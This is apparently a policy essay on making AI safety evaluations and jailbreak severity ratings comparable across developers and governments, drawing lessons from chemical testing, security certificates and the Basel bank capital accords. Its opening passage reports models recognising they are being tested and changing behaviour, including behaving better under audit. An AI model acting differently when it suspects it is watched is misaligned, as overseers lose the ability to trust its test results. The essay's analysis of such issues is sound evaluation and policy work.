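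Both explanations could be true, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. UK AISI's caution seems right for now. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in real use, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the more favourable explanation.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. It may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case its 32 percent figure would overstate the danger. A standard test would have to distinguish a model that thinks its target is fake from one that thinks its behaviour is being tested.

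The problem appears to be growing. Cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the newer Mythos 5.2 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, investigators found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often this happened but said little about how much it changed the model's behaviour.

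### What can stay fixed

A standard can specify how testers choose questions, how they keep them out of training data, what they record and when they must replace questions, without fixing the questions themselves. The network's guide already asks evaluators to check whether leading models score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to tell them apart, and to label each version of a test so that readers can tell whether two scores came from the same version. Under rules like these, testers would have had a reason to replace SWE-bench Verified when it declined, while keeping the same standard.

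Common reporting rules would also help with test awareness. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses and to discuss how it might affect the results. If UK AISI had published only the attack rates from its investigation, for example, readers would have seen a large improvement between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 and had little reason to doubt it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that evaluators should aim to provide enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. The Canadian institute also accepts that they should withhold dangerous details, such as biological test questions and jailbreak methods. A standard could require testers to give these details to another qualified tester even when they can't publish them.

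This reply to the objection works better for capability tests than for behavioural tests. A good procedure can reveal that a benchmark has become too easy, but there is no established way to measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. The guide calls this an open line of research. For now, governments could reasonably standardise how testers run and report behavioural tests, but it would be premature to treat a low rate of bad behaviour as proof that a model is safe.

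### How governments accept each other's chemical tests

Governments had a similar problem with chemicals. A company that wanted to sell a new pesticide in several countries might have had to repeat the same animal tests for each. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. A member government must accept safety data from another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice.

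The guidelines describe how to carry out each test, including the doses, the duration and what to measure. The laboratory principles cover matters such as staff, equipment, record-keeping and archives. National authorities inspect laboratories and audit their studies. In the 1970s, American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated results. Written methods would not have prevented that fraud, so governments had good reason to insist on inspections and audits.

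The system has lasted, and several countries outside the OECD have joined it. The OECD estimated in 2019 that it saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. It has also continued through large changes in the tests. In 2002 the OECD withdrew its traditional test for the lethal dose of a swallowed chemical, after adopting alternatives that use fewer animals. The duty to accept data stayed the same when the test changed, which is close to what AI testers would need.

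Governments agreed to accept each other's data but kept the right to draw their own conclusions, so two countries can use the same study and reach different decisions about a pesticide. A similar agreement for AI could let the US government accept a British test as evidence without requiring either government to adopt the other's threshold.

AI testing has the beginnings of test guidelines but no equivalent of the inspected laboratories used in chemical testing. Chemists can also keep a sample of the substance they tested, while an AI developer can change a model and go on selling it under the same name. Models, unlike chemicals, can behave differently because they are being tested.

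### Why recognition of security certificates narrowed

The Common Criteria, a standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, was less successful. It combined earlier American, Canadian and European schemes in the 1990s. In 1998 the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to recognise each other's certificates, and more than twenty countries eventually took part. Licensed laboratories evaluated the products, usually for a fee from the seller, and a national authority issued the certificates.

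Certificates carried one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, and countries recognised those up to level 4. The level described how thoroughly the laboratory had examined the product, not how secure it was. Sellers could also largely define the security claims that the laboratory checked, so two products with the same level might have met quite different requirements. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 based on requirements intended for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", a description that does not fit the internet.

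In 2014 the participating countries narrowed the agreement. They now recognise a certificate in full only if the laboratory tested the product against detailed requirements that governments, companies and laboratories wrote together for that type of product. They generally recognise other evaluations only up to level 2. Some European countries kept a separate agreement that recognises higher levels, especially for smart cards and similar devices, where their laboratories had long worked together.

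AI developers could repeat this mistake if the label "independently evaluated" came to cover whatever each developer had asked its evaluator to check. It would be safer for governments to accept foreign results only for tests they have specified together in detail. At present that would probably mean a few automated capability tests, with red-teaming and tests of agents added once institutes working separately can show that they get similar results.

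## Getting other developers to use the method

Even if every tester got the same result, a method would spread only if developers other than Anthropic had a reason to use it. The events of June gave them one, because the US government kept a rival's most advanced product off the market for more than two weeks and other companies could not tell which jailbreaks would get them the same treatment. An agreed rating might have helped them predict this.

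Cooperation had not protected Anthropic, which weakens this motive. The company had held a testing agreement with the government since 2024, and government staff had tested Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them before launch. A competitor could reasonably conclude that its own contact with the Commerce Department was more useful than a shared scale. OpenAI was already holding separate talks about GPT-5.6 while Anthropic negotiated.

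Anthropic has a commercial reason to want others to join, because its new classifier interrupts some harmless coding and a rival without one can sell a less obstructive product. In *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, Revell (2026) reported in July that Logan Graham, who heads the company's frontier red team, was asking for standards across the industry. Other developers want something similar. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability and for stronger public bodies to test models before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that government testing of the most advanced models should be mandatory and should build on practices already emerging in industry. These appeals are weak evidence of support for any particular method, since each company can hope that the common standard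 will resemble what it already does.

### One government tester for several developers

A government tester can spread a method without persuading developers that the method is good. If CAISI applies one method to every model it receives, a developer that wants to know its result in advance has a reason to run the same tests itself.

CAISI has agreements with at least five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them. The Commerce Department announced three more on 5 May 2026. Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with UK AISI alongside its CAISI agreement.

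| Developer | Government body | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | CAISI | August 2024, since renegotiated | At signing: access to major new models before and after release, and joint research |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | CAISI | May 2026 | National security capabilities and risks, tested in classified environments |
| Microsoft | UK AISI | May 2026 | Research on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts |

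According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI will study versions of the models with reduced or removed safeguards, which only the developers can supply. These versions show roughly the most that a jailbreak could unlock. Anthropic's scale scores capability gain by comparing what a jailbreak unlocks with what attackers could get elsewhere. A tester who has studied several companies' models with reduced or removed safeguards knows better than any one developer what is available elsewhere.

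The American and British institutes showed that outside testers can compare rival developers' models even if the developers haven't agreed on a method. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and compared it with Claude models on the same tasks.

The agreements are voluntary and seem to require very little of the companies. Nextgov/FCW's account mentions no minimum number of evaluations and no score that a model must reach. It also mentions no power for CAISI to delay a release and no commitment by any company to use CAISI's methods in its own testing. Because the tests take place in classified environments, outsiders will find it hard to check whether CAISI treats the five developers alike.

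Microsoft is helping to develop test methods as well as having its own models tested. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* describes work with CAISI and NIST to make adversarial testing more systematic and reproducible, including shared frameworks, datasets and workflows. The government had therefore already agreed to develop test methods with Microsoft, a competitor of Anthropic, when Anthropic published its draft jailbreak scale in July. The two projects could be compatible, since Microsoft's covers how to attack models and Anthropic's covers how to grade what the attackers find. But CAISI would have to combine them, and it has few staff.

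### Industry bodies and outside evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum has a practical use for a jailbreak rating. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. A company that warns its competitors about a jailbreak needs a way to say how urgent the warning is. The rating is very new, though. The Forum's list of publications included no jailbreak scale in September 2026, and Ferreira reported the proposal on 10 November.

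If all six of the Forum's announced members used the rating, it would cover most of the leading American developers, but not xAI or any company based abroad. Another body may soon compete with the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Other developers would find it hard to ignore a scale that all three used. The new body might adopt the Forum's rating, or it might write its own and leave developers divided between the two.

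Outside evaluators can reach developers that belong to neither group. Gray Swan runs its own benchmarks on new releases and has published reports on 78 models, and its test of safeguards against chemical misuse covers 54. A developer doesn't have to sign anything to appear in these rankings, and a low ranking may embarrass it into improving.

Rankings help people compare models more than they help developers adopt a common test method. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which is sensible but means that developers can't run the same test themselves. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis also measure different things, so a developer can advertise whichever ranking places it highest. An evaluator would do more than a ranking to spread a common method if several developers hired it to test their models before release and it used the same procedures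 for each.

### Customers and cloud platforms

Artificial Analysis presents its safety index as a way to help users and decision-makers choose a model. If enough buyers chose that way, developers would want a good score. But customers have less reason to care about jailbreaks than about ordinary software flaws. A company that runs flawed software may itself get hacked. If someone jailbreaks a model to attack a power company, the attack harms the power company. The developer's other customers may not notice it, though they would notice if a stricter classifier refused their coding requests.

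Cloud platforms probably have a stronger interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models alongside their own, so a dangerous jailbreak could damage their reputations as well as the developer's. They can also test the models they sell, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 in June. All three helped draft Anthropic's scale. If they asked every developer on their platforms to report serious jailbreaks using that scale, smaller developers would have little choice but to comply. The platforms might hesitate, because the same rule would apply to their own models and a developer could move its business to a less demanding platform.

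### How frontier safety policies spread

The frontier safety policy, in which a developer sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, is one example of an idea that spread from a single organisation to most leading developers. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise.

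METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A little over two years after the first policy, most of the best-known Western developers had published one, but eight of the twenty companies that had made the promise were not on the list. The total has probably grown in 2026, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Policies written to satisfy that law are weaker evidence of voluntary adoption than the first twelve.

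The twelve policies differ in what they cover:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
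| Testing for the model's full capability | 7 |

Every policy covers accountability, which a company can satisfy in many ways. The least common element is a stated intention to draw out a model's full capability, which is also the element closest to a shared test method. METR lists seven companies with that element, but not xAI or Magic, the two that rely most on benchmark scores. The omission matters because a low score may only mean that the tester made little effort.

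Policies that share an element can still apply it differently. In the versions METR compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI. Anthropic's corresponding threshold depends on whether the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, and has no reference date. The longer such policies stay in force, the more these baselines will diverge from the jailbreak scale's baseline, which moves over time.

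*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies against risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The assessment acknowledges that these criteria are demanding for such a young field, so the comparison between companies is more informative than the low marks. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, 20 points above Anthropic and three times the median.

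Companies copied the form of the policies much faster than the content, because publishing a policy earned them credit with governments and the press, while a precise test or a strict threshold could later delay a product. METR (2025) has made the form even easier to copy by writing a template that companies can adapt, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The jailbreak scale could spread in the same uneven way. Several developers might announce that they rate jailbreaks from None to Critical while each decides for itself what attackers can already do, so the same jailbreak could be rated Medium at one company and High at another.

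### How one company can stop the spread

A developer may adopt a method only after some of its competitors have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. The table applies his model to five invented developers, and their thresholds are not estimates for real companies.

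| Developer | Threshold in case 1 | Result | Threshold in case 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Adopts first | 0 | Adopts first |
| B | 1 | Adopts second | 2 | Does not adopt |
| C | 2 | Adopts third | 2 | Does not adopt |
| D | 3 | Adopts fourth | 3 | Does not adopt |
| E | 4 | Adopts fifth | 4 | Does not adopt |

In case 1, A adopts the method without waiting for anyone. B needs one other adopter, so it follows, and each new adopter brings in the next until all five companies use the method. In case 2, B needs two other adopters. Only A has adopted, so neither B nor anyone else follows. The average threshold is 2 in case 1 and 2.2 in case 2, so someone who interviewed the five companies would find them almost equally willing in both cases, even though only A adopts the method in case 2.

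In the stalled case, an industry body could help by getting B and C to agree to adopt the method on the same day. Each needs two other adopters, and each could then count A and the other. D and E would then follow. A government could get the same result by requiring only B to use the method. Persuading E to lower its threshold from 4 to 3 would achieve nothing, because E would still be waiting for the others.

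Adoption can also reverse. Suppose all five developers in case 1 use the method and B drops it after an embarrassing result. E now has only three fellow adopters, so it leaves. D then has two and leaves, and C has one and leaves, so A is again the only adopter. This happens only if the others can leave freely, so a method is much more secure once a company would lose a contract or a licence by dropping it.

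Real developers also care about who has adopted a method. OpenAI might give more weight to Google's decision than to those of three small companies. Developers can respond only to adoption they can see, so a company that uses a scale in confidential tests doesn't encourage others to adopt it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have fairly low thresholds for adopting Anthropic's scale because they helped to write it, so OpenAI, Meta and xAI are the more informative cases among American developers.

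### Who uses the scales today

It is unclear whether any developer routinely uses either Anthropic's scale or the Forum's. Anthropic presented its scale as an early draft for discussion and named no company that had adopted it. The Forum's scale was still a proposal in November.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, could show that a developer is using Anthropic's scale. A card would show this if it listed the jailbreaks found in testing, with a level and the four axis scores for each. Results on capability tests would not be evidence of use, because those tests measure what a model can do rather than how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, reports results of this kind from cyber tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

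The terms of a bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws, could also show that a developer uses the scale if rewards depended on the rating. When Anthropic announced its HackerOne programme for Fable 5, it did not say that it would rate submissions on the scale or pay by level. Other companies may have no such terms to check, because outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to them, according to Gleave and co-authors. A developer could also commit to a scale in its safety policy. The twelve policies that METR compared date from 2025 or earlier, so they could not have mentioned a scale drafted in July 2026.

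Most leading developers probably don't use either scale yet, though some may do so privately. This is weak evidence about the scales' prospects, because the vulnerability score they are modeled on had been out for more than two years before any large industry required it.

### Who stays outside, and why

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI failed even though it had published a safety policy and signed an agreement with CAISI, so taking part in formal arrangements is a poor measure of whether a company tests well.

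None of the twelve policies METR counted came from a Chinese company, although the Beijing developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was among those that made the promise in Seoul. Chinese developers have reasons to avoid a scale written by an American company with help from the US government. A serious rating could support new restrictions on their products. Sharing details of an unrepaired jailbreak would also require trust, which is scarce when American officials accuse leading Chinese firms of military ties. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny those allegations, according to the Future of Life Institute. American testers can examine some Chinese models anyway. Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI had assessed DeepSeek's models and concluded that they lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. But such assessments give DeepSeek no reason to adopt the method.

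Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers think China's embrace of such models is helping it close the gap with the United States. Anthropic's scale fits these models badly. Developers can't repair copies already downloaded, so almost any jailbreak of an open-weight model could qualify for the higher level that the scale allows when there is no quick fix. Users can also remove many safeguards without a jailbreak, by training the model further. A company that adopted the scale for its open-weight models could therefore hardly do well on it, and the scale would miss much of the risk those models create. A common capability test would be more useful for these models than a common jailbreak scale.

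Companies that take safety seriously may also prefer their own scales. A developer's internal levels determine who has to approve a release and which protections a model needs, so changing the definitions would mean reopening those decisions. The developer would also be unable to compare new results with its old ones. Lawyers may worry that a jailbreak rated "Critical" on a public scale would be damaging evidence in a lawsuit. Developers also disagree in good faith about method. The Frontier Model Forum says that each of its members has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for those threats can be challenging. A company that has spent years refining its own method may think the shared one is worse.

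A developer could keep its own scale and still make its ratings comparable by publishing the four axis scores for each serious jailbreak, with the date and the list of tools it compared the jailbreak with. Outsiders could then work out the common rating and see where the developer's own rating differed. This would take much less work than replacing an internal policy, so it is probably the most that reluctant developers would agree to at first under a voluntary scheme.

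## How a US and British agreement on bank capital spread

A method that starts with two parties can spread quickly when both control something others need. On 8 January 1987, American and British regulators proposed a common way to measure whether a bank had enough capital. By July 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from twelve countries, had adopted a standard for all its members. More than 100 countries later followed it, although no treaty required it.

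A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay, so a bank with more of it can withstand more bad loans before its depositors lose money. But shareholders earn a higher return when the bank runs on less of their money, and they don't bear the full cost if it fails, so regulators set minimum capital levels.

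### What the standard measured

The American and British regulators counted each asset at a percentage of its value, called a risk weight. A simple ratio of capital to total assets would treat a government bond like a loan to a struggling company. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) used five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent. International banks needed capital worth at least 8 percent of their weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of that capital had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves.

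| Asset worth $100,000 | Risk weight | Weighted value | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond from the government of a rich country | 0 percent | $0 | $0 |
| Loan to another bank for a year or less | 20 percent | $20,000 | $1,600 |
| Mortgage on the borrower's home | 50 percent | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| Loan to a company | 100 percent | $100,000 | $8,000 |

A company loan therefore needed twice as much capital as a mortgage of the same size. A bank holding all four assets would have $400,000 in total, or $170,000 after weighting, so it would need $13,600 of capital.

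The weights were crude, and the Committee acknowledged that they involved "some broad-brush judgements". A loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a risky one. The weights also changed in negotiation. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) did not single out mortgages, so an ordinary home loan would have carried a 100 percent weight. The Committee cut this to 50 percent, reasoning that such loans had led to very low losses in most countries.

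### Why the earlier talks had stalled

The Basel Committee, founded in 1974, had no legal powers and worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision. *Varieties of Regulation* (Prabhakar, 2013) traces its slow progress. In the early 1980s members accepted the idea of risk-weighted ratios. A working group reported in 1983 that it could agree on the best form of capital but not on whether to count anything else. In March 1984 the Committee's chairman, Peter Cooke, wrote that he did not expect the work to be easy or quick.

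Countries disagreed about the definition of capital because their banks relied on different forms of it, so a strict definition would have cost some countries' banks much more than others'. German regulators counted only equity and retained profits. American regulators also accepted some subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other creditors. Japanese banks owned shares that had risen greatly in value and wanted to count the unrealised gains. French banks, which had a state guarantee, held very little capital of any kind.

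Paul Volcker, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had reason to hurry because the Latin American debt crisis had weakened large American banks. Congress had also told regulators in 1983 to set capital requirements and to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. On 2 September 1986, Volcker raised the matter with Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, at a dinner in Leigh-Pemberton's home. The two central banks already had similar views on capital, and the Bank of England had used risk weights for years. The two banks published their proposal four months later.

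The US and British proposal was far from complete, as the regulators had not yet chosen the minimum ratio and had kept some national differences. Claims on local authorities carried a 25 percent weight in Britain, while most carried 50 percent in the United States. Two of the three American agencies also recorded their disagreement with the weights for long-term government securities. Still, the proposal gave other countries a specific text to accept, change or resist, which years of general discussion in Basel had not produced.

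### Why Japan and continental Europe joined

The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed the hope that Japan and the other large economies on the Committee would follow. It also said the common minimum would apply to all banks in both countries. This would probably have covered the local subsidiaries of foreign banks, and most international banks needed to operate in New York or London.

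In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue that the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to make the existing arrangements unavailable. The two January documents contain no threat to exclude anyone, but a foreign regulator could have seen the risk of exclusion without one.

Other governments had reasons besides access to these markets. According to Prabhakar, Japan's finance ministry had struggled to impose risk-based rules on its own large banks and used foreign pressure to overcome their opposition. A former Bank of England official told him that the Japanese were "willing participants". Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained that the bilateral deal violated Community law. European governments were already negotiating a common ratio in Brussels and had good reason to make sure that any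 Basel standard matched their own.

The Americans and British also made concessions. At a meeting in Switzerland in April 1987 they moved towards the definition of capital that the Europeans had negotiated. The final text divided capital into two tiers, with equity and disclosed reserves in the first and most of the disputed items in the second. Japan had asked to count up to 70 percent of its banks' unrealised gains on shares and was allowed 45 percent. Germany won limits on subordinated debt and on reserves for bad loans but was still dissatisfied. The 1988 text records that one unnamed country thought only core capital should count and would keep pressing for a change.

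The eighteen months between the bilateral proposal and the Basel standard understate how long such a process takes, because the Committee had already discussed the subject for years, and banks then had four and a half years to comply.

### How countries outside the Committee followed

The standard did not legally bind even the Committee's members, and each had to write its own rules. American regulators did so in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, and the European Community put similar requirements into directives. The Committee sent its text to supervisors worldwide to encourage them to adopt it for banks with significant international business.

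By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had implemented the Basel standard. Quillin notes that they did so without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic campaign. According to Quillin, regulators wanted "to be seen to be enforcing" the standard, and banks wanted to comply with it. A bank that met a well-known minimum could more easily persuade foreign lenders that it was sound. Some regulators outside the Committee were paying attention before the standard existed. The Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking (1987), for example, listed the US and British agreement among the factors that would affect supervision there.

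The number of adopters is a poor guide to how strictly each applied the standard. A regulator that mainly wants to be seen enforcing a rule can adopt the 8 percent figure but define capital loosely or be slow to classify loans as bad. Frontier safety policies spread similarly, with companies copying the form faster than the content.

### The dispute over motives

Scholars disagree about why governments wanted the standard. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) argues that they cooperated because they shared a problem and no country could protect itself alone. New financial instruments had made national rules largely ineffective at monitoring global banks, and governments were learning more about the risks to the international system.

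Oatley and Nabors think American domestic politics was the main cause. Congress wanted banks to hold more capital after the debt crisis, but American banks objected that this would further disadvantage them against foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones. According to the Cato Institute's *Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement. American politicians could then satisfy voters without losing business to Japan, and foreign banks would bear part of the cost. This is why Oatley and Nabors call the agreement redistributive.

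The political scientist Beth Simmons gave market power a broader role in a 2001 article on financial regulation. In her account, the dominant financial centre sets a rule that suits it, and other countries decide how to respond. They tend to copy a rule on bank capital because a bank that looks weaker than its competitors has more trouble attracting business. This helps explain why the rule spread well beyond the countries the United States had reason to pressure.

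Prabhakar doubts that either market power or competition with Japan was decisive. He argues that the Federal Reserve wanted an international standard to strengthen its position against rival American regulators, who opposed risk-based capital and supported plans to take away some of the Fed's powers. He also notes that Japanese banks could raise new capital more cheaply than American ones, so meeting the standard may have cost them less each year. This is a good reason to doubt that the deal gave American banks much relief, though they may still have hoped it would.

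The official texts support parts of both Kapstein's account and that of Oatley and Nabors. The Committee said it wanted a more stable banking system and less competitive inequality between international banks, and the Bank of England said it was responding to growing demands from such banks for convergence. According to the Mercatus Center's *Basel Risk-Weighted Capital Standards*, Kapstein himself reported that Congress wanted any increase in capital to be multilateral. Concern about stability probably put the subject on the agenda, and competition made a purely American rule unattractive. Market power helps explain why other countries took the proposal seriously, but it can't explain the concessions they won, which make more sense given that every member could block the result.

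### When banks used their own models

In 2004 the Committee agreed on a second version of the standard, Basel II, which let banks estimate risk themselves if their supervisors approved. A bank could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would lose in a default. A formula then turned these estimates into a risk weight for the loan, whereas the original standard had given every company loan the same weight. The new weights were less crude, but two banks could now follow the same standard and report different capital ratios for the same loans.

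The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) measured how much banks' risk assessments differed. The Committee asked 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and large companies. Because the borrowers were identical, differences in the assessments came from the practices of the banks and their supervisors. The Committee then estimated how much these differences would change the capital ratio of a bank that would otherwise report 10 percent.

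For 22 of the 32 banks, the result was within one percentage point of that benchmark. The others differed by as much as two points in either direction. A bank with $10 billion in capital would report 12 percent if its risk-weighted assets were about $83 billion, and 8 percent if they were $125 billion. At the extremes, one bank's methods could make the same loans look 50 percent riskier than another's.

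The estimate is rough because it assumes that each bank would treat its whole portfolio of such loans as it treated the sample. The sample was also a hard test, because governments and large companies rarely default and banks had little data for estimating their losses. Most of the variation in the banks' actual risk weights, up to three quarters, came from differences in what they owned.

Banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky the borrowers were, and minimum capital requirements depend on that level of risk. Similarly, two AI testers might rank ten jailbreaks in the same order of severity and still disagree about which ones are "Critical", especially since there is even less data on AI catastrophes than on defaults by governments. Several developers and government institutes could easily copy the Committee's design by separately rating the same set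 of jailbreaks.

In revisions completed in December 2017, the Committee limited how much a bank could gain from its models. A bank's weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give, a rule known as the output floor. If the standard method gives $100 billion and a bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Its minimum capital at 8 percent rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion.

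Adoption of the floor was slow. The revisions were due to take effect in January 2022 and phase in over five years, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Support Conclusion of Reforms to International Capital Standards*. American regulators proposed their version only in July 2023, according to UK Finance's *Identifying and tackling frictions in the UK-US regulatory regimes for global banks* (2023). Developers that want to keep their own jailbreak scales could accept a similar limit, under which their rating could be at most one level below the rating on a common scale. For the limit to be effective, someone other than the developer would have to calculate the common rating.

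### What the two governments had that AI testers lack

The American and British regulators already supervised banks and could inspect a bank's books and raise its minimum capital if they thought it was weak, but CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The US government as a whole has stronger powers, as the export controls in June showed, but it used them without an agreed test or score.

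The two governments could also influence foreign banks by controlling access to New York and London, and AI testers would find that influence hard to match. The United States has considerable influence over the leading developers because most of them are based there. Britain has a respected testing institute, but losing British customers would probably hurt an AI developer much less than exclusion from London would have hurt an international bank. Neither country can stop people elsewhere from downloading a Chinese open-weight model.

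The parties to the agreement were also different. In 1987 both were governments, and the banks that would have to meet the standard could comment on it but did not sign it. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote a scale that would rate weaknesses in its own products. The regulators were not neutral, since each wanted a definition of capital that its own banks could accept, but they had to negotiate with foreign regulators who wanted something else. Other countries could also join as equals and change the text, whereas a rival developer or a foreign government can only send Anthropic comments on its draft.

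A joint method from CAISI and UK AISI would be a closer parallel to the bank capital agreement. The two institutes have already assessed models together, and they could invite the other members of the international network to revise a common proposal. But they would lack bank regulators' legal powers, so other countries would adopt the method only if they found it useful.

The two-tier definition of capital might help testers agree on which existing tools to compare a jailbreak with. They could first rate each jailbreak against a short list of tools that everyone accepts, such as public scanners. They could then publish a second rating that also takes account of disputed tools, such as jailbroken rival models. A developer could claim credit for the longer list, and readers would see how much the disputed tools changed the rating.

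## The US government's classified tests and the September 2026 accord

The US government tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, but an executive order of June 2026 made the tests secret, and the White House has withheld the framework that tells developers how to take part. By contrast, the American and British bank regulators published their formula in 1987, so any bank could work out its own ratio and object to the weights. Six companies signed a public accord on auditing in September 2026, but its reported wording doesn't specify a test method.

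### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Much of the order is about defending government networks, but Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August.

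| Task | Who is responsible | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified tests and design the framework | The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | The White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST) |
| Make the determination on covered frontier models | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other Department of War officials |
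| Choose trusted partners for early access | Developers and the federal government together | Nobody named |

Officials consult the Commerce Department about the tests, but the order does not list it among those consulted on the determination. The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce body that has testing agreements with at least five developers. A developer could therefore submit one model to two federal testing programmes, and the order does not specify how the two sets of results should relate.

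The order is also slightly unclear about what the NSA director decides. It directs officials to determine the threshold and assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read strictly, this covers only where the threshold is set. Under a later clause, developers ask "the Federal Government", with no agency named, whether a particular model is over the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as also giving the director the final decision on each model. The drafters probably meant this, since a threshold is of little use until somebody applies it.

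Developers that join the framework can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Trusted partners are selected organisations that get a model early, for example to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. This first limited release may come well before the model goes on general sale. The order sets no 30-day minimum, so a developer that offered three days of access would still be within its terms.

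A designation has few direct consequences. The order doesn't require a covered model to have particular safeguards or let the NSA forbid its release. Section 3 states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models, but this limit applies only to that section. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Anthropic's models. Developers may decline the tests, but the order doesn't protect them from the government's other powers if they do.

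The tests cover only part of AI safety. They measure what a model can do in cyberattacks, so they would not show whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They also don't measure how a model tends to behave or how serious a jailbreak is. The results could still help someone using Anthropic's jailbreak scale, because the NSA would know which other models give attackers the same help. But someone publishing a rating could hardly cite classified results as evidence.

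### The unpublished August framework

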